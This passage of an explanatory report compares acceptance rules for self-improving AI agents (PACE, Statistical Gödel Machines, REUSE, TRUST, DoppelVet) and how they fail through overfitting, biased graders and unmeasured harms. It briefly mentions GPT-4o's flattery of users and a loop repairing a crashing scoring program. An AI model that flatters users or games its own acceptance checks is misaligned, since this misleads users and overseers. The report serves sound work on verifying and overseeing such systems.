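A system can run its own tests after every small change, when sending each change to an outside evaluator would be too slow or expensive. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search, assisted by a language model, to write small sets of tests for an agent's code. These tests rejected 59.9% of rewrites that changed how the code behaved, compared with 25.3% for the project's existing tests. The new tests gave false alarms 4.0% of the time and took 3.5 seconds per decision. Because improvements also change behaviour, these tests are better at catching accidental damage than at recognising progress.

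Systems can also find faults in the tests people give them. On one of AIDE²'s tasks, a scoring program crashed whenever a single case failed. The loop added a small repair so that one failure no longer spoiled the whole evaluation.

When a system takes on a new kind of work, the only tests available may be ones it writes itself. People can't write a complete specification after every change, and if a developer forbids self-testing until a benchmark exists, the system has no way to catch even simple errors. SEAL therefore lets the model use its own tests for debugging, but passing them isn't enough for a version to be promoted.

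Even very basic checks can make a large difference. The coding agent that Ren and colleagues improved without benchmark results had to pass only automatic checks that each new version could start, call its tools and run. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 85.6% with those checks, but ended at 59.4% when the researchers removed them. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the checks led to a fall from 64.0% to 51.3%.

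Leaving out the task results saved time and money. With the same underlying model, a run took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The improvements also carried over better to other benchmarks:

| Method | Gain on SWE-bench Pro | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' method | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |
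| Darwin Gödel Machine | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |

Adaptive overfitting is a natural explanation for the last two methods' lack of progress elsewhere, because they used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the method that never used results from those tasks also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other two benchmarks. The benchmarks must also differ in how much room they leave for this kind of improvement. Wang and colleagues found better transfer in their own experiments, where their agent rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on unseen tasks.

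Ren and colleagues' loop could not recognise a bad update that still ran. In one run, the agent's performance fell after two of its five accepted changes, although it rose overall to 86.7%. The researchers learned this only by testing the agents on the benchmark afterwards.

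## What rule should a new version pass before it replaces the old one?

A company that has measured B's lead over A still needs a rule for acting on it. The loosest rule promotes any candidate with a higher score. Stricter rules require evidence that the lead is more than chance, and some also allow for how many other candidates the company has tested. In the invented example, A and B had different results on 101 of the 500 tasks. Four rules would set these hurdles for B:

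| Rule | Wins needed out of 101 | Lead on 500 tasks | Tasks needed to detect a true 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher score | 51 | 0.2 points | 160 |
| Paired test at 5% | 60 | 3.8 points | 1,400 |
| REUSE, first round with eight candidates | 67 | 6.6 points | 3,600 |
| 5% error budget split over 1,600 comparisons | 71 | 8.2 points | 5,200 |

The last column shows how many tasks each rule needs to have an 80% chance of promoting a version that is truly 3 points better. (The 1,750 tasks calculated earlier were for the slightly stricter two-sided test.) B won 58 of the 101, so only the loosest rule promotes it.

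### A 5% test for each candidate

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a self-improving agent that keeps every higher-scoring change to a researcher who runs many tests and believes whichever ones succeed. It proposes a betting test, also called PACE, like the one for noticing a changed judge. The stake starts at 1, grows by 50% each time the candidate wins a disagreement with the incumbent, and shrinks by 50% each time it loses. PACE promotes the candidate if the stake ever reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the candidate is no better.

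PACE can detect a large improvement after a few tasks, because eight wins in a row are enough for the candidate to pass. But with bets of this size, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements, and B won 57%. Its 58 wins and 43 losses would leave a stake of about 0.002. PACE would keep A unless a lucky run of early wins had already taken the stake to 20. Smaller bets suit smaller gains, but even bets of 15% would leave a stake of only 3.1.

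ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models while a second model repeatedly edited their prompts. The test reused the same 40 problems to choose between prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that an edit could remove. Keeping whichever prompt scored higher led to about three promotions per run, and 30% to 42% of these were false. PACE promoted only the one real improvement.

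In another experiment, no large improvement was available. Keeping the higher-scoring version led to 13 to 21 promotions per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the largest lost nothing, so many of these promotions were pointless but harmless. PACE averaged less than one promotion per run.

PACE reduces false promotions but also misses some real gains. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, keeping whichever version scored higher gained 18 points, while PACE gained 14. ZayxShawn accepts that PACE is the wrong tool when real gains are tiny and missing one is worse than a false promotion. PACE's 5% limit on the chance of a false promotion also applies to each candidate separately, so testing 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false promotions on average.

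### One error budget for the whole run

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making at least one false promotion. It divides an allowed error rate, such as 5%, among all the comparisons. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to self-improving systems. It uses a statistical test in place of the mathematical proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed before each change. When the number of tests isn't known in advance, one of the paper's schedules gives the $k$-th test a share of $0.05/[k(k+1)]$. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

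The later tests can miss most real improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test with up to 512 observations had a 28.7% chance of detecting a certain modest gain at the 5% significance level. At the stricter level used for the tenth test, the chance fell to 4.6%.

In their simulations, between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs contained a false promotion with a 5% test for each candidate, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the shared budget. But at least 98.7% of this reduction came from runs whose only false promotions had no effect on performance. Runs under the shared budget also ended with lower performance in all four settings and used more tests.

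Testing mattered more in an experiment where a program chose settings for a numerical calculation. When the program promoted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs adopted a harmful change. Adding the shared budget prevented all of these errors and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but required about nine times as much testing. A 5% test for each candidate did equally well with slightly less testing.

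### How REUSE counts possible histories

Neither kind of test allows for adaptive overfitting. REUSE, which Sun and colleagues proposed in September 2026, lets a system use one sealed test set repeatedly and still limits the chance of any false promotion to 5%. Each round has four steps:

1. The system proposes up to $K$ candidates, using development data that it can study freely.
2. REUSE runs each candidate and the incumbent on the sealed tasks and applies the paired sign test to the tasks on which they disagree.
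3. If any candidates pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest lead.
4. The system learns which candidate REUSE promoted, or that it promoted none. It never sees the scores or the results on single tasks.

The fourth step makes it possible to use the same counting argument that limits overfitting when a designer receives only a few bits of information. Once the development data and the system's random choices are fixed, its next candidates depend only on the history of promotions, so each possible history leads to one set of candidates. REUSE divides the error budget among all the comparisons that could arise from these histories.

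Suppose $p$ promotions have happened before round $t$. They could have fallen in any $p$ of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, and each could have chosen any of $K$ candidates. That gives $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories, each followed by $K$ new candidates. With a total budget of $\alpha$, each candidate gets

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ divide the budget among the rounds and the possible numbers of promotions, so that the total stays below $\alpha$.

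In the first round, with eight candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, the budget per candidate is

$$\delta_{1,0} = \frac{0.05}{2 \times 2 \times 8} \approx 0.0016.$$

REUSE uses half of this error allowance for the sign test and the other half for a lower limit on how much the promoted version has improved, which it keeps for auditors. A candidate whose results differ from the incumbent's on 100 tasks must therefore win at least 67 of them to get a p-value below 0.0008, compared with 59 for an ordinary 5% test.

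REUSE starts out less strict than a budget split evenly over 200 rounds of eight candidates, but it soon becomes stricter (in round 7, if it has promoted nothing). By round 200, a candidate needs 77 wins out of 100 if there have been no promotions, or 91 if there have been three. Later improvements would therefore be very hard to get accepted if a system used the sealed test in every round. If the system instead chose its best candidate on development data and had used the sealed test only four times before, the fifth candidate tested would need 72 wins after three promotions.

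### The trial on forest data

Sun and colleagues tried the rules on a standard machine learning task, in which a program predicts from map data whether a patch of forest is a particular type. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each rule 30 times for each size of test set and measured true gains on 50,000 held-out examples.

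| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 test items | True gain, 2,000 test items | False promotions, 10,000 test items | True gain, 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Budget split over 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

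REUSE met its guarantee, but the programs it produced were no better than those from simply keeping the best candidate. The false promotions did little harm because the drops in accuracy were small and the loop could recover from them. The worst one, with 2,000 test items, lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. Too much caution did far more harm. With the evenly split budget and 2,000 items, ten of the 30 runs promoted nothing.

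The contrast between REUSE and the split budget comes partly from how they searched. REUSE developed its candidates on a separate set of 20,000 examples and submitted only promising ones to the sealed test. It could therefore combine several small improvements into one large enough to pass, while the split budget had to approve each small step separately. In a later set of runs, REUSE used the sealed test about four times in 200 rounds.

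Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that used the sealed test in every round. With 2,000 items, it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, even fewer than the split budget's 38. To get REUSE's results, a developer therefore needs plenty of development data as well as the formula.

The sealed test was useful in another experiment, where the researchers weakened the development check so that worse candidates got through. REUSE rejected all nine harmful or useless candidates. Promoting every submitted candidate without the sealed test led to six false promotions across ten runs, although the final gains were again similar.

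The guarantee holds only if the sealed tasks are a random sample of the work the system is meant for, played no part in its development, and reveal nothing to the system except the promotion decisions. If an engineer reads one failed task and mentions it to a colleague who designs the next candidate, the guarantee no longer holds. REUSE also can't correct a biased grader. The trial involved predicting forest types, a simple task with many cheap test items, so it can't show how REUSE would work for an agent with 500 expensive ones.

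### Limiting the share of false promotions

A developer who expects many promotions may not mind a few false ones, provided most are real. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose TRUST, a rule that limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. Each accepted change makes the rule more lenient, because one more mistake would be a smaller share of the total. In a run of 30 rounds with a limit of 30%, the standard allocation tests the first candidate at the 1% level. The level rises to 6% after five promotions.

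They compared the rules on agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory and workflow. The agents used two current language models on three benchmarks, with five runs for each combination:

| Rule | Share of promotions that were false | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher score | 46% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, two variants | 0% | 0 and 2.8 |
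| TRUST | 3% | 24.8 |

Almost half of the promotions under the loosest rule were false, yet its final gain was close to the best. The Statistical Gödel Machine made only three promotions in all its runs, so it hardly improved the agents. These results agree with the forest trial, although five runs are too few to rank the three leading rules. The loosest rule was also less steady, with its agents falling by up to 5.0 points from an earlier peak on average, compared with 0.05 points under TRUST.

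TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the experiment, a change counted as harmful under the guarantee only if it lowered performance by 10 points or more. The guarantee also requires the developer to guess how much reusing the tasks inflates the scores, and Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate this from data.

### The case for ignoring significance

All these tests treat the incumbent as the better version until the evidence shows otherwise. Some economists reject that starting point. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. The service has to use one treatment or the other, and keeping the old one can also be a mistake.

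By the same argument, if switching is free and a point lost matters as much as a point gained, the company should promote B whenever its expected performance is higher than A's. With typical past effects of 1 point, shrinkage put B's expected true lead at 0.6 points and its chance of being better at 75%. Keeping A because B failed a significance test would mean choosing the version that is probably worse.

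A developer who doesn't trust any prior can compare the rules by their regret, the average performance lost by not always choosing the better version. Suppose the company promotes B if its measured lead exceeds $c$. Let $\delta$ be B's true lead and $s$ the standard error, here 2 points. The regret is

$$R(\delta) = \begin{cases} \delta\,\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{c-\delta}{s}\right) & \text{if B is better,} \\[2ex] |\delta|\,\Phi\!\left(-\dfrac{c+|\delta|}{s}\right) & \text{if B is worse,} \end{cases}$$

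which is the size of the mistake multiplied by its probability. The largest values over all possible $\delta$ are:

| Rule | Worst regret if B is worse | Worst regret if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher score ($c = 0$) | 0.34 points | 0.34 points |
| 5% test ($c = 3.3$) | 0.02 | 1.67 |

By this measure, the 5% test makes sense only if a point lost through a false promotion is about a hundred times as bad as a point lost through a missed improvement. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) notes that, in common kinds of medical trial, choosing the treatment with the best average result comes close to minimizing the largest possible regret. The economists Manski and Tetenov recommended judging treatment decisions by regret in 2016. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts one of their objections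 to significance tests, that the theory gives no reason for the conventional error rates.

### When caution is worth its price

Switching to a new version usually creates work. The company may have to repeat its safety tests, and customers may have to adjust prompts they wrote for the old version. The company can decide how many points of improvement would justify this work and promote B only if its expected true lead is larger. In the example, the expected true lead is a fifth of the measured lead. B's measured lead is therefore large enough if the threshold is half a point, which requires a measured lead of 2.5 points, but not if the threshold is one point, which requires 5.

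Wu and colleagues point out that restoring the old version from a checkpoint doesn't recover the compute already used or the improvements that a different search might have found.

Losses may also matter more than gains, because customers who have built their work around what A can do may be more upset by a new failure than pleased by a new success. Under the same assumptions, B is still worth promoting unless losing a point is more than about 5.5 times as bad as gaining one is good. A ratio of 5.5 reflects a strong preference for safety, but it is far below the hundredfold ratio implied by the 5% test.

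Hidden harms are harder to include in the calculation because the score doesn't measure them. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated sushi restaurant, where an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the food. With either of two updates, the agent arrives in the same number of steps and gets the same score, but with one of them it knocks the sushi over. An acceptance rule that uses only the score can't distinguish between the two updates, however strict it is.

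Before accepting an update, their method deliberately searches for another one with exactly the same results but visibly different behaviour, runs both from the same starting point, and asks a judge which is less safe. In simulated worlds of this kind, the share of ten-round runs that got worse at some point fell from 30.4% to 0.4% with this method. It needs a simulation that can be replayed exactly, and it accepts no update if it can't find a suitable alternative.

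The risk of undiscovered harms also justifies some preference for the old version, A. Customers have used A for months and reported many of its faults, but nobody outside the company has used B.

In a long chain of updates, the best rule depends on what the proposals are like. Suppose a loop tests 100 changes, each on fresh tasks with a standard error of 2 points, and each change truly raises or lowers performance by half a point. The expected total effect is then:

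| Rule | All changes harmful | Half helpful, half harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher score | −20 points | +5 points |
| 5% test for each change | −1.5 | +1.3 |
| 5% budget split over 100 changes | 0 | 0 |

If the proposals are as often good as bad, the loosest rule makes the most progress, because errors in both directions largely cancel and the better changes are still accepted more often. If the proposals are mostly bad, the same rule gradually ruins the system. The strictest rule is safe in both cases but makes almost no progress with changes this small. A developer can find out which case applies by thoroughly testing a random sample of proposals before choosing a rule. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-improvement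 can go.

Medical statisticians call a gradual decline over successive updates bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated long series of updates and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without error control. Two policies with error control limited it and still approved most of the good updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the guarantees of such error-control policies assume the data come from the same source throughout, which may not be true if patients or customers change.

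Rules that tolerate small losses, such as TRUST and SEAL, can allow bio-creep, in which those losses add up over successive versions. Comparing the current version directly with a much older one can reveal this, and REUSE can make that comparison from its stored results. In the forest trial with 2,000 items, the direct comparison guaranteed an average gain of at least 3.1 points over the starting version, while adding up the guarantees for each step gave a minimum gain of only 0.9 points.

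### Steps from the first test to full release

No single rule covers chance, a biased grader, repeated use of the test and harms that the test doesn't measure. A company can deal with them separately, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Fix the metric and the threshold before seeing any results. If the company compared two equally good versions on ten unrelated metrics, the chance that B would pass a 5% test on at least one is 40%. Deciding in advance costs almost nothing, but the company should also write down which unexpected findings could still block the release.

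2. Test both versions on the same tasks. Pairing reduces the luck of the task selection, but the company has to run A again whenever the tasks change.

3. Repeat the runs. This makes a lucky run less likely to decide the matter, but running each version four times takes 4,000 attempts instead of 1,000.

4. Check the judge against people. Human labels can reveal that the judge is more lenient towards one version. This is often the most expensive step, because it can take hundreds of labels per version. If programs do the grading, engineers can instead read some of the tasks on which the versions disagree and look for faulty tests.

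5. Confirm the winner on sealed tasks. This catches the winner's curse and adaptive overfitting. The company has to write new tasks and resist looking at the results in detail. Zhang and colleagues also recommend freezing the shortlist of candidates before the held-out evaluation begins, so that nobody can adjust a candidate in response.

6. Release in stages. Suppose B has a fault that ruins one session in 2,000. A test of 500 tasks has only a 22% chance of including such a case. If customers run a million sessions a day, giving B to 1% of them would expose about five sessions to the fault on the first day, compared with 500 in a full release. This step takes time and uses some customers as testers. It also works only if someone notices the fault, and the small trial before the GPT-4o launch missed the flattery because users liked it. OpenAI has since said that it will sometimes add an earlier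 phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

7. Keep the old version ready. This doesn't catch any faults, but it limits how long they last. The company has to reserve computing capacity for A and make sure A can still read any data or memories that B has changed. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for staged release and a defined way back for agents that change their own programs too. Going back can still take a day, as it did with GPT-4o.

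The last two steps make it reasonable to accept weaker evidence in the earlier ones. If the company can give B to 1% of customers and withdraw it within minutes, wrongly promoting B does little harm, so a 75% chance that B is better is enough reason to try it. If B would go to every customer at once, or would write the next hundred versions of itself, the company should collect more evidence first.
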